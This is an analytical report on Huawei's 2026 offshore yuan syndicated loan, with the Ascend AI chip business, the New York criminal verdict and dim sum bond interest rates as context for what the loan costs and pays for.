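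This was probably the loan that Huawei completed in 2020. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that Huawei's previous offshore syndicated loan was from that year, and the Chinese news site 观察者网 put it at 11.8 billion Hong Kong dollars. At 7.80 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, this is $1.51 billion, almost exactly what Huawei had asked for, and the currency was one of the three on offer. The timing also fits, because the July loan took two months to close, and a similar delay would have pushed a deal first reported in late November into the new year.

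No known report connects the request with the completed loan, so the match is an inference. The HK$11.8 billion figure could also be a misdated reference to the July 2019 loan, which was for HK$11.7 billion. This seems less likely, because Huawei repeatedly asked for about $1.5 billion, and two loans of that size would be almost equal in Hong Kong dollars.

Without the names of the 2020 lenders, it is unclear whether any foreign bank lent to Huawei again that year, and therefore whether the 2026 loan is Huawei's second or third offshore loan from Chinese banks alone.

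The currency of Huawei's loans also changed, from US dollars and euros to Hong Kong dollars and then to yuan. Payments in US dollars generally pass through banks in the United States, so US law can apply to them. Starkman reports that ICBC's bankers discussed financing another client, the Russian mining company Nornickel, in yuan to avoid dollar transactions. Huawei may have had similar worries, but in late 2019 it was still willing to borrow in US dollars. By 2026, low yuan interest rates were reason enough to borrow in yuan.

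### Between 2020 and 2026

Huawei seems to have regularly replaced its offshore loans of the 2010s with new ones as they came due. The five-year loan of August 2013 was due in August 2018, and Huawei raised the same amount that September. The August 2014 loan was due in August 2019, a month after Huawei's first loan from Chinese banks alone. The July 2015 loan was due in July 2020, the year of the HK$11.8 billion loan. Huawei may have repaid some of these loans early, but the sizes and dates match too well for coincidence.

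The cycle stopped after 2020. The September 2018 loan was due in September 2023, and the five-year part of the July 2019 loan was due in July 2024. Bloomberg's dates imply that Huawei took out no new offshore syndicated loan in 2023 or 2024.

Huawei was still borrowing heavily elsewhere, with total borrowings of about 308 billion yuan at the end of 2023. The two Hong Kong dollar loans of 2019 and 2020 were worth roughly 20 billion yuan together, so they accounted for at most about 7% of that. Most of the rest must have come from other bank loans and bonds.

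Selling bonds in mainland China let Huawei borrow without depending on foreign banks. Its commercial paper covers only temporary needs, but its medium-term notes run longer and can replace a bank loan. Huawei was still selling both in the first half of 2026.

Huawei has less cash relative to its debt than it did before the US restrictions. At the end of 2018, its cash and cash equivalents were 2.6 times its total borrowing, according to Bloomberg. At the end of 2025, the ratio was about 1.5, even with short-term investments counted as cash. Huawei is still far from financial trouble at that level.

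Huawei may have borrowed offshore again in October 2026 partly to replace the seven-year part of its July 2019 loan, as it had replaced earlier loans. That part had a bullet maturity, so all of it was due in July 2026, three months before Bloomberg reported the new loan.

This can be only part of the explanation. The split between the two parts is not public, but even if the whole $1.49 billion had been in the seven-year part, it would account for about two-thirds of the new loan. Huawei also did not take out a new offshore loan when earlier ones came due in 2023 and 2024. Huawei could once have made the 2026 repayment from spare cash, but it came at a much less convenient time, after operations had used up 39.9 billion yuan in half a year.

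### The verdict in New York

The US criminal case was still open when the six banks made the 2026 loan. The trial began in Brooklyn in September 2026. On 24 November, about a month after the first report of the loan, the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts. The convictions include bank fraud, wire fraud and sanctions violations, according to Frank (2026), in *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, reported that the jury acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiracy to obstruct justice.

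Huawei plans to appeal. Its lawyer, Brian Heberlig, called the acquittals a vindication, and the defence argued that prosecutors had falsely presented isolated wrongdoing by a few employees as a conspiracy. No individual stood trial. The United States had dropped its case against Meng as part of the deal that let her return to China in 2021.

The court is due to sentence Huawei in September 2027, and the penalties could total billions of dollars. A $5 billion penalty, to pick an arbitrary figure, would be about 33 billion yuan, more than twice the new loan and about a fifth of the cash Huawei held at the end of June 2026. It would weaken Huawei's finances but would not by itself stop the company from repaying its banks.

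The borrower might also face the penalty. The defendants were Huawei Technologies Co. and three subsidiaries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations, Fraud, Conspiracy* (2026), and 观察者网 named Huawei Technologies Co. as the borrower. The six banks knew about the trial when they lent, and presumably allowed for a conviction. The verdict gives foreign banks a further reason not to lend to Huawei, because a jury has now found that it lied to its bankers.

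## The Ascend chips and their buyers

Bloomberg's sources linked the loan to Huawei's spending on AI chips. That spending includes payments to engineers who design the chips, a foundry that makes them, memory suppliers, a packaging plant that joins the chips to the memory, and assemblers who build them into servers.

### What Huawei pays for, and when

Huawei pays to design a chip years before selling it, and that money is spent whether or not the chip succeeds. By October 2026 it had finished designing its current generation, the Ascend 950, so its design spending was going into later chips.

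Production starts with wafers, the silicon discs on which a foundry prints many copies of a circuit. Each copy, once cut out, is called a die. SMIC, mainland China's largest foundry, made the main dies of an earlier Ascend chip, the 910C. An advanced wafer usually spends about three months in the foundry, and customers may have to pay a deposit to reserve a place in the queue.

Memory can tie up cash for even longer, because a company that may not be able to get high-bandwidth memory next year has good reason to buy it now and store it. Packaging then joins the dies and the memory stacks on a common base, and a fault at this step can ruin parts that Huawei has already paid for.

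The last step, assembling the chips into boards, servers and clusters, is quicker, but the products are very large. Huawei's Atlas 950 system links up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. Buyers of such systems often hold back part of the price until everything works, so Huawei can still be waiting for money after delivery. Customer deposits bring in some money before delivery, and a seller whose products are scarce can usually insist on them.

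### The roadmap beside Nvidia's

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions because running an AI model has two stages. The model first processes the user's whole request at once, which mainly takes computing power. It then produces the answer piece by piece, and the chip must read a large part of the model from memory again for each piece, so fast memory matters more. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage and the 950DT for the second stage and for training models. Both use the same processor die, but the 950DT's memory is two and a half times as fast.

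The table gives Huawei's plans as of September 2026. The figures for the 960 and later chips come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in The Register. The Nvidia figures come from Nvidia's published specifications. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. FP8 and FP4 are number formats that use eight and four bits, and chips calculate faster in FP4.

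| Chip | Available | FP8, petaflops | FP4, petaflops | Memory, GB | Memory speed, TB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First half of 2026 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
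| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2 | – | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 5 | 15 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 17 | 50 | 288 | 22 |

Huawei is about three years behind Nvidia in computing power. In 2028, its Ascend 970 should roughly match the FP4 speed that Nvidia's B300 had in 2025. The gap in memory is smaller. The Ascend 960DT is planned to have as much memory as Nvidia's Rubin and slightly less than half its memory bandwidth, while Rubin computes more than twelve times as fast in FP4. On these numbers, Ascend chips are a better substitute for Nvidia's for generating answers than for training models.

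Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, told China Daily in September 2025 that "we cannot manufacture at TSMC", the leading Taiwanese foundry, and that single Huawei chips therefore lag behind Nvidia's. He added that Huawei's skill in connecting machines let it build larger systems. Peddie calculates in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super* that an Atlas 950 system needs 160 cabinets to deliver 16,000 petaflops in FP4, while Nvidia gets 18,000 from five. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan, however, thinks that better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap. Both can be right, since a customer with enough space and electricity may not mind the extra cabinets. But the approach requires a great many chips, and Huawei doesn't have enough.

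Huawei has also brought its release dates forward. In September 2025, rotating chairman Xu announced a single Ascend 960 for the end of 2027 (Xu, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, 2025). A year later, another rotating chairman, David Wang, split it into two chips and promised the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960DT, the training version, is therefore due three quarters early (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

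The new dates put more strain on Huawei's cash. The 960DT is now due about one quarter after the 950DT, so Huawei has to buy parts for both at the same time. Any 950DTs it doesn't deliver quickly will also compete with a better chip.

They may add less to the total computing power that Huawei can sell. A 960DT has twice the FP8 speed of a 950DT but also needs twice the memory. If Huawei's memory supply is fixed, it can make only half as many 960DTs as 950DTs, with the same combined speed. The 960DT's faster memory would still help models generate answers.

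### Prices

Huawei does not publish a price list. The best figures come from Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), which relied on three unnamed people. The prices are for accelerator cards, which combine the processor with memory and other components. The last column shows how many cards 15 billion yuan would buy at the September price.

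| Card | Price at the start of 2026, yuan | Price in September 2026, yuan | Cards for 15 billion yuan, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 | Above 110,000 | 136,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 | Above 80,000 | 187,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Not yet on sale | Above 250,000 | 60,000 |

The 950DT's price had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, depending on the contract, so Huawei was quoting between 167,000 and 208,000 yuan in July. A week after the Reuters story, a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), put the increase at 60%. Huawei may have quoted customers different prices, or it may have raised the price again. Both outlets link the rise to scarce parts, and Bloomberg reported that Huawei gave customers this reason.

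A 950DT costs about three times as much as a 950PR, but the two share a processor die, so the die's design can't explain the extra 170,000 yuan. Some of the difference may arise because Huawei puts its best dies in the 950DT, and some because customers will pay more for a scarce product. But the main physical difference is the memory, and Reuters' sources said that memory accounts for a large share of an accelerator's production cost.

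### Output and revenue

The only recent figure for the 950DT's output is vague. One of Bloomberg's sources said parts shortages would limit output to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2026, according to *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of Bloomberg's article.

Huawei's statements allow a rough check for the older 910C. On 17 September 2026 the company said it had deployed more than 1,000 clusters of a type that holds up to 384 of these chips, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). A year earlier the number was just over 300. The roughly 700 clusters added that year would contain at most about 270,000 chips. Huawei also sells the 910C in other servers, so total 910C output was probably higher.

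The usual figures for Huawei's AI chip revenue are $7.5 billion in 2025 and about $12 billion expected in 2026. They don't come from Huawei's audited accounts, but they seem to originate with the company, because a ServerNews headline attributes to it a forecast of 60% growth in AI chip revenue, which is exactly the increase from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. If so, they are not independent estimates. Huawei probably made the forecast before the summer's price rises, so 2026 revenue may be higher.

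Huawei's chip revenue can grow much faster than the number of chips it sells. If the average price rose by 25%, Huawei would need to sell only 28% more chips to raise revenue by 60%. A shift in sales towards the more expensive 950DT would have the same effect. At September's prices, Huawei would take in $12 billion, or about 80 billion yuan, by selling either 320,000 950DTs or a million 950PRs.

Huawei's Ascend business is still small compared with Nvidia's. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, or about as much every 12 days as Huawei expected from Ascend in the whole year.

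Inside China, Huawei is probably ahead of Nvidia. Xu said in October that Ascend seemed to have overtaken Nvidia there, based on the data Huawei could collect, but he gave no market share or method. Nvidia's results support his claim. H200 chips sold to Chinese customers under US licences brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or under $890 million in the quarter, while Huawei's forecast works out at about $3 billion a quarter. Nvidia's figure excludes smuggled chips, which Bloomberg describes as modest in number, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

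The forecast also weakens the case that chips explain Huawei's need for cash. Huawei's inventories grew by 82.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than the Ascend line was expected to bring in over the full year. If Ascend earns the group's average gross margin of about 46%, the chips sold in 2026 would cost only about 43 billion yuan to make. So either a large part of the new stock is for phones, cars and network equipment, or Huawei was also buying chip parts for 2027.

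Some of those parts could be for the 950DT, which was not due until the fourth quarter. At the same margin, 300,000 of these cards would cost about 40 billion yuan to make. Even if Huawei had bought every part for them by the end of June, that would account for about half of the growth in inventories.

### Whether money limits production

Huawei has been turning customers away, which a company short of money but with plenty of chips to sell would not do. Xu said in October 2026 that Ascend supply fell far short of demand in China and that Huawei had no plans for a full expansion abroad, and he urged suppliers to work faster and make more. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, had reported in August that even the older chip had sold out. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that by 21 September Huawei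 had put off its global launch because it could not meet demand in China.

Huawei still wants customers abroad. Bloomberg reported that it was exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets and trying to export small quantities of chips, and its cloud business planned to rent out Ascend computing from the end of November. Renting lets Huawei gain foreign customers while using fewer of its scarce chips, since it keeps the chips and several customers can share them.

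The shortage appears to be real. Huawei's word alone wouldn't establish it, because the company is raising its prices and benefits from talk of a shortage. But Bloomberg's unnamed sources independently described a lack of parts, and Huawei's smaller rivals Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised their prices too. Huawei's claims alone are unlikely to have caused price increases across the market.

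The first bottleneck is the foundry. Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, said that China's advanced factories could not make enough chips for both phones and AI, 虎嗅网 reported. Making more Ascend chips can therefore mean making fewer Huawei phones. The factories have to print circuits with deep-ultraviolet machines, because China's own extreme-ultraviolet machines are still in development and export controls keep out foreign ones. Deep-ultraviolet light draws coarser lines, so a foundry has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes more machine time and adds chances for error. In the 2025 speech, Xu said he expected mainland chipmaking to lag for a long time.

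Errors lower the yield, the share of dies that work. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes the yield for Ascend chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a wafer costs 70,000 yuan and has room for 64 dies, and that each processor needs two. A 50% yield gives 16 processors at 4,375 yuan each, and a 25% yield gives eight at 8,750 yuan each. The extra cost is small beside a selling price of 250,000 yuan, but Huawei gets half as many processors. So if wafers cost anything like this, a low yield matters mainly because it wastes scarce factory time.

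Huawei lists the 950DT in versions with 36, 32 or 28 computing cores, which probably lets it sell some imperfect dies by switching off their faulty cores.

Memory is the second bottleneck and may be the tighter one for the 950DT. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for advanced high-bandwidth memory. Since Washington tightened its controls in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have relied increasingly on the grey market, where this memory typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay, Reuters' sources said.

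Huawei has responded by designing its own memory. It says the 950 series uses two types, called HiBL and HiZQ, but it hasn't explained where or how they are made. They can't yet be plentiful, since one of Bloomberg's sources said high-end memory was among the parts holding back the 950DT. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in June that global memory supply would stay tight beyond 2027 because new factories take so long to build, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026).

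These shortages show in Huawei's own data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch usually estimates a site's electrical power from public documents and satellite images of its cooling equipment, then works out how many chips that power could run. To do so it has to assume which type of chip the site uses, so the 7% figure is less certain than it looks.

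Epoch's explanation, which matters more than the exact percentage, is that China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less computation per unit of electricity. One site can't represent a whole country, and Huawei may spread its chips over many smaller sites. But Horinger is among China's largest AI data centres, so one would expect to find the chips there if Huawei had them.

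Huawei can still use money to ease its memory shortage by paying grey-market prices, ordering earlier, and putting down deposits that smaller rivals can't afford. Over several years, state investment in foundries can also add factories. But in the short run, when every Chinese chipmaker is bidding for the same memory, extra cash mostly raises the price. The 15 billion yuan is therefore unlikely to add many chips to Huawei's output in 2026 and 2027. It could more easily help the company pay for chips it would have made anyway, which now cost more because of the shortage.

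### DeepSeek and other customers

The best-known Ascend customer is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory based in Hangzhou. Bloomberg reported in early September 2026 that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. That would be larger than any publicly known Ascend cluster. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) also called it a plan, while AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) called it an order. This difference matters to a lender because a signed order with a deposit makes revenue much more certain than a plan does.

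Delivery could take more than a year, since Huawei has other customers to supply. If Huawei makes a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026, DeepSeek would want a large part of them, and Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek would buy more if it could. Deliveries that run through 2027 would overlap with the newer 960DT, so DeepSeek may ask for some of those chips instead.

DeepSeek does not currently plan to train models on these chips, one source said, although Huawei designed and promoted the 950DT for that too. The lab has tried to train earlier models on Huawei's chips but still relies on Nvidia's for training. It intends to use the 950DTs to run finished models, which suits Ascend's relatively strong memory.

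In early December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run models on Ascend chips and said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is stronger evidence than a purchase plan, because a laboratory has to get its software working on a chip before it can serve paying users with it. It does not show that the big delivery has begun, because "Ascend 950" covers both versions and the 950PR had been on sale for months.

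Software has long been a reason to stay with Nvidia, since engineers have to adapt and retest a model when they change chips. By early October, two months before it released that code, DeepSeek had published tools that let developers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Huawei hardware, according to 虎嗅网. Huawei benefits from these tools without paying for them, because its next customer has less work to do.

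It is less clear how DeepSeek will pay. At 250,000 yuan each, 160,000 cards would cost 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, which is half of Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026. DeepSeek was in talks to raise billions of dollars for its infrastructure when Bloomberg reported the plan. If DeepSeek can't pay in advance, Huawei may have to sell on credit, and would then need more of its own cash to finance the sale.

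AsiaAI.FYI values the purchase at only $2.56 billion, or $16,000 (about 106,000 yuan) a chip. That is close to the price of the older 910C and less than half the price Reuters' sources reported for the 950DT. A customer this large would probably get a discount, but a discount of more than half is unlikely while Huawei is raising prices for everyone else, so the higher total is more likely to be right.

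Other Chinese technology companies are reportedly moving their 2027 chip budgets to domestic suppliers. One reason is that a data centre takes years of coordinated building, purchasing and programming, and 虎嗅网 argues that one licensed delivery of Nvidia chips isn't enough to plan around. ByteDance already buys from several Chinese chipmakers. According to Reuters' sources, Huawei is its largest domestic supplier, ahead of Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX.

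When Huawei can't deliver, such budgets may go to rivals like Iluvatar, which doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and diverted some that it had set aside for its own use. A larger Chinese budget for 2027 will therefore not automatically increase Huawei's sales. But it makes Huawei less likely to be left with unsold Ascend chips and puts it in a good position to ask for deposits, both of which should reassure its lenders. Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market for AI computing to be worth as much as 646 billion yuan by 2030, three years before the last repayment on a seven-year loan would fall due.

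### The loan spread over 160,000 chips

If Huawei used the whole loan for DeepSeek's 160,000 chips, it would have

15,000,000,000 ÷ 160,000 = 93,750 yuan per chip.

This is more than the price of a 950PR, about 85% of the price of a 910C, and less than 38% of the price of a 950DT. Because Huawei is the seller, the relevant figure is how much it must spend on each chip before the customer pays. The chip prices would matter if DeepSeek were the borrower, since a buyer has to pay the full price.

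No reliable figure for that cost is public. At the group's gross margin of 46.1%, a card that sells for 250,000 yuan would cost 134,750 yuan to make, and 160,000 of them would cost 21.6 billion yuan. The loan would cover about 70% of that. It would cover the full amount only if Huawei's gross margin on the 950DT were at least 62.5%. Scarcity might allow such a margin, but the price of grey-market memory makes it hard to reach.

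If DeepSeek paid a 30% deposit, Huawei would receive 75,000 yuan per chip, or 12 billion yuan in all, and would need only 9.6 billion yuan from other sources. The 30% is an example, as the terms of DeepSeek's purchase are not known.

Huawei also wouldn't need the money for all 160,000 chips at the same time. Suppose it delivers them evenly over a year and pays for parts an average of six months before the customer pays for the chip. Without any deposit, it would then have about half of the 21.6 billion yuan, or 10.8 billion, tied up at any moment, because the cash from each batch can pay for the next. On these assumptions the loan is more than enough for DeepSeek's chips, and Huawei could reuse the money for other customers until it has to repay the banks.

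The interest would hardly affect the card's price. At 3% a year, for example, borrowing 134,750 yuan for six months costs about 2,000 yuan, while the price of the same card rose by 42,000 to 83,000 yuan in the two months before September. Slightly better or worse loan terms therefore matter much less to Huawei's chip business than what it pays for memory.

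## What yuan borrowing costs: the offshore bonds of Chinese technology companies

Nobody has reported the interest rate on Huawei's loan, but several other Chinese technology companies borrowed offshore yuan in 2026 by selling dim sum bonds, and some of their rates are public. Judging by those rates, Huawei pays roughly 400 million yuan a year in interest, a little over half of what it would pay on the same sum at typical dollar rates.

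### The bond sales of 2026

The largest borrower was Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat and publishes video games. It sold its first yuan bonds, worth 9 billion yuan, in September 2025, according to *Tencent, Swire boost Hong Kong debt market with US$5.2b multi-currency deals* (Qi, 2026). In 2026 it sold four more issues totalling 41 billion yuan. The table lists these alongside bond sales by the food-delivery company Meituan, the online retailer JD.com and the video app Kuaishou. A dash marks terms missing from the reports.

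| Issuer | Date of sale | Billion yuan | Tenor, years | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou | January 2026 | 3.5 | – | – |
| JD.com | April 2026 | 10 | – | – |
| Tencent | June 2026 | 11 | 10 | 2.50% |
| Tencent | June 2026 | 4 | 30 | 3.10% |
| Tencent | October 2026 | 20 | 10 | 2.40% |
| Tencent | October 2026 | 6 | 30 | 3.00% |
| Meituan | October 2026 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.50% |
| Meituan | October 2026 | 3.5 | 10 | 3.10% |

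Tencent's two June issues total 15 billion yuan, the same as Huawei's loan. Tencent sold even more in October. Investors ordered over 105 billion yuan of that month's two issues, about four times what was on sale, and Tencent cut the rates it had first proposed by half a percentage point, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent raises $7.2b in debt sale as demand defies AI scrutiny* (2026). Investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order, so actual demand was probably smaller. Still, a big Chinese company could clearly raise 15 billion yuan offshore that month if investors were comfortable with its legal position.

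Internet companies used most of the money from these bonds to repay or replace older debt and for general business purposes, according to 界面新闻's *中企出海融资大换仓* (2026). Zhang Qiongwen, an analyst at the Chinese rating agency Golden Credit, told the outlet that soaring AI investment was the immediate reason for the rush to issue them. Both can be true, because a company that replaces old debt can invest the cash it would otherwise have used for repayment. Tencent's capital spending, which includes data centres and computing equipment, more than doubled to 96.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

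Huawei's three named lenders would have known what comparable borrowers were paying when they made the loan. ICBC's Hong Kong arm, Bank of China and China Construction Bank were among the banks coordinating Tencent's October yuan bond sale. *美团第二次发布点心债，筹资80亿人民币* (申妈的朋友圈, 2026) reported that all three banking groups also worked on Meituan's sale two weeks later.

### How fast the market has grown

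In October 2026 Chinese issuers paid an average of 2.34% on new dim sum bonds and about 5% on fixed-rate dollar bonds, according to Golden Credit's figures in 界面新闻. The averages for 2025 were 3.28% for dim sum bonds and 5.9% for dollar bonds worldwide, according to 证券时报's *腾讯、快手、京东扎堆发行 年内点心债规模超9000亿元*. The figures for the two years cover different sets of issuers, so they don't show exactly how far yuan rates fell, but in both years companies paid far less to borrow yuan than dollars.

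Low rates have attracted many borrowers. Bloomberg counted 1.05 trillion yuan of dim sum bonds sold by 15 October 2026, already more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Firms Turn to Dim Sum Bonds for Offshore Financing* (2026). The Chinese data provider Wind counted 2.05 trillion yuan by 25 November, 74% more than a year earlier, according to 中国证券报's *点心债市场扩容 人民币资产更受青睐* (2026). The two companies must count different things, probably differing on very short-term bank debt, because six more weeks of sales can't explain a total nearly twice as high.

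The growth rates are even less certain than the totals. China's central bank put issuance in the first half of 2026 at 896 billion yuan, up 94%. Wind counted almost the same amount by late June, 902 billion yuan, but put the increase at about 50%, so the two must disagree about how much companies sold in early 2025. Still, 2026 is a record year in both Bloomberg's and Wind's figures.

Dim sum bonds have also overtaken dollar bonds on Hong Kong's exchange for the first time. They made up about 38% of the bonds listed there in 2026, against 31% for dollar bonds.

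Foreign governments and international bodies now sell offshore yuan bonds too. Perry Kojodjojo, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, told Yicai Global that such issuers, including Indonesia and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, accounted for more than a third of sales, up from less than a fifth in 2024. Huawei's choice of offshore yuan in October 2026 was therefore quite ordinary, though its use of a syndicated loan was unusual.

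### Why yuan rates are lower

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in 2022 to fight inflation. It has cut them several times since, but repeated bouts of inflation have kept market rates high. China's central bank kept monetary policy fairly loose over the same period, and Chinese rates fell. By October 2026, the US government was paying over three percentage points more than the Chinese government to borrow for ten years. The gap peaked at about 3.6 points early that month.

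Tencent's October sale shows how much this difference affects a company's borrowing cost, because Tencent sold ten-year bonds in both currencies at the same time and on the same terms. It paid 2.40% in yuan and 6.10% in dollars, according to 腾讯控股's *根据全球中期票据计划完成发行18亿美元及人民币260亿元票据* (2026). Investors in both bonds were judging Tencent's ability to repay over the same ten years, so the extra 3.7 points on the dollar bonds had little to do with the company.

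久期财经's *腾讯控股发行合计18亿美元债券，息票率6.1%和6.75%* (2026) reports that Tencent's dollar bond yielded 6.119%, 0.90 points more than US government bonds of the same length. The US government was therefore paying about 5.2%, and the other 0.90 points were for the risk of lending to Tencent. If the Chinese government was paying between 3.0 and 3.6 points less than the US government, that difference accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap between Tencent's two bonds.

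In June, Tencent paid 2.50% to borrow for ten years in yuan and 5.00% in dollars, according to 腾讯控股's *根据全球中期票据计划对24.5亿美元及人民币150亿元票据进行定价* (2026). Over the next four months, its dollar rate rose by 1.1 percentage points and its yuan rate fell by 0.1, so yuan borrowing became more attractive mainly because dollar borrowing became more expensive.

Low rates in mainland China don't automatically carry over to Hong Kong, because the offshore yuan is a separate pool of money. The main link between the two bond markets is Southbound Bond Connect, which lets approved mainland institutions buy bonds in Hong Kong. If dim sum bonds pay noticeably more than similar mainland bonds, these institutions buy them and push their rates down. In 2026 the rate on ten-year Chinese government bonds sold offshore stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the mainland rate.

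In June 2026 Chinese regulators let six large insurers use the scheme, and in July the central bank raised the scheme's annual limit from 500 billion to 800 billion yuan. The central bank also raised the amount of yuan it makes available to Hong Kong's monetary authority from 200 billion to 500 billion. Insurers like long bonds because they have to pay claims decades in the future, which helps explain how Tencent could borrow yuan for 30 years at 3.00%.

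### An estimate of Huawei's interest bill

Meituan's October bonds offer a convenient starting point because their terms fall on either side of Huawei's seven years. The company sold both at face value, according to Morningstar's *Meituan to Raise $1.20 Billion Via Offshore Yuan Bond Sale* (2026), so the stated rates are also what investors earn. Five-year money cost 2.50% and ten-year money 3.10%. Seven years is two-fifths of the way from five to ten, so a straight line between the two rates gives

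2.50% + 2/5 × (3.10% − 2.50%) = 2.74%.

At 2.74%, interest on 15 billion yuan would be 411 million yuan a year. At 5%, it would be 750 million, or 339 million more. The table shows the yearly interest at several rates from October 2026.

| Rate used | Per year | Interest on 15 billion yuan, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Average for Chinese issuers' dim sum bonds | 2.34% | 351 |
| Tencent's ten-year yuan bond | 2.40% | 360 |
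| Meituan's yuan bonds, adjusted to seven years | 2.74% | 411 |
| Average for Chinese issuers' fixed-rate dollar bonds, approximate | 5.00% | 750 |
| Tencent's ten-year dollar bond | 6.10% | 915 |

The 5% average is probably too low to compare fairly with a seven-year loan. It is slightly less than the US government was paying to borrow for ten years in mid-October, so it must include many shorter bonds. Huawei would probably have paid more than 750 million yuan a year in interest to borrow the same amount in dollars for seven years at a fixed rate.

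The estimate for the yuan loan also depends on how Huawei's lenders judged its credit. Moody's and S&P rated Meituan's bonds Baa1 and BBB+, three steps below Tencent's A1 and A+. On ten-year bonds, Meituan paid 0.70 percentage points more than Tencent had two weeks earlier. If the six banks considered Huawei as safe as Tencent, its seven-year rate could be below 2.40%. International investors might well have charged Huawei more than Meituan because of the criminal trial in New York, but the lenders were all Chinese banks.

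Some of the other assumptions matter less. Rates usually rise faster between five and seven years than between seven and ten, so the straight-line estimate may be a few basis points too low. Five basis points would add 7.5 million yuan a year. The contract may somewhat predate Bloomberg's report of 22 October, but Tencent's ten-year yuan rate moved by only 0.1 percentage points between June and October.

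A larger source of uncertainty is that Huawei took out a loan rather than issuing a bond. Meituan's rates are fixed until its bonds fall due, while the rate on a syndicated loan usually moves with a benchmark. If Huawei's rate floats, 411 million yuan is an estimate for the first year and a poor guide to the seventh. But Huawei's rate may be fixed, as the African Export-Import Bank planned for the yuan part of its own syndicated loan.

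Huawei's 2019 loan is another check on the estimate. Huawei then offered 160 basis points over the benchmark for seven years, including fees. At the same margin, the new loan would cost 2.74% only if the benchmark were 1.14%. If the benchmark was higher, either Huawei now pays a smaller margin than in 2019 or the loan costs more than Meituan's bonds.

Banks may also want extra interest for a loan that they can't easily sell. This matters less in the dim sum market than it would in dollars, because most buyers of dim sum bonds keep them until repayment. Banks charge upfront fees on loans, but companies also pay banks to sell their bonds. In June, Tencent put its net proceeds from 15 billion yuan of bonds at 14.94 billion yuan, so fees and other costs took about 0.4%.

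If Huawei repays all the principal at the end, it would pay 411 million yuan of interest each year, or about 2.9 billion yuan over seven years. With seven equal yearly repayments at the same rate, total interest would be about 1.6 billion yuan. The rate would probably also be slightly lower, since the banks would get their money back sooner.

A year's interest, 411 million yuan, is about 0.6% of Huawei's 2025 net profit, so a rate one percentage point higher or lower would hardly matter to the company.

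### Who keeps the saving

A company saves the whole difference between yuan and dollar interest rates only if it has yuan to repay the debt with. Suppose a company that earns only dollars borrows 15 billion yuan for seven years at 2.74%. At October's exchange rate of about 6.65 yuan to the dollar, it receives $2.26 billion. To pay the interest and repay the principal, it has to buy yuan at the exchange rate on the day of each payment. If the yuan has risen by the time the loan is due, repaying the principal costs more than the $2.26 billion the company received.

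The loan is still cheaper than a 5% dollar loan as long as the yuan rises by less than a certain amount each year. The break-even rise is

1.05 ÷ 1.0274 − 1 ≈ 2.2% a year.

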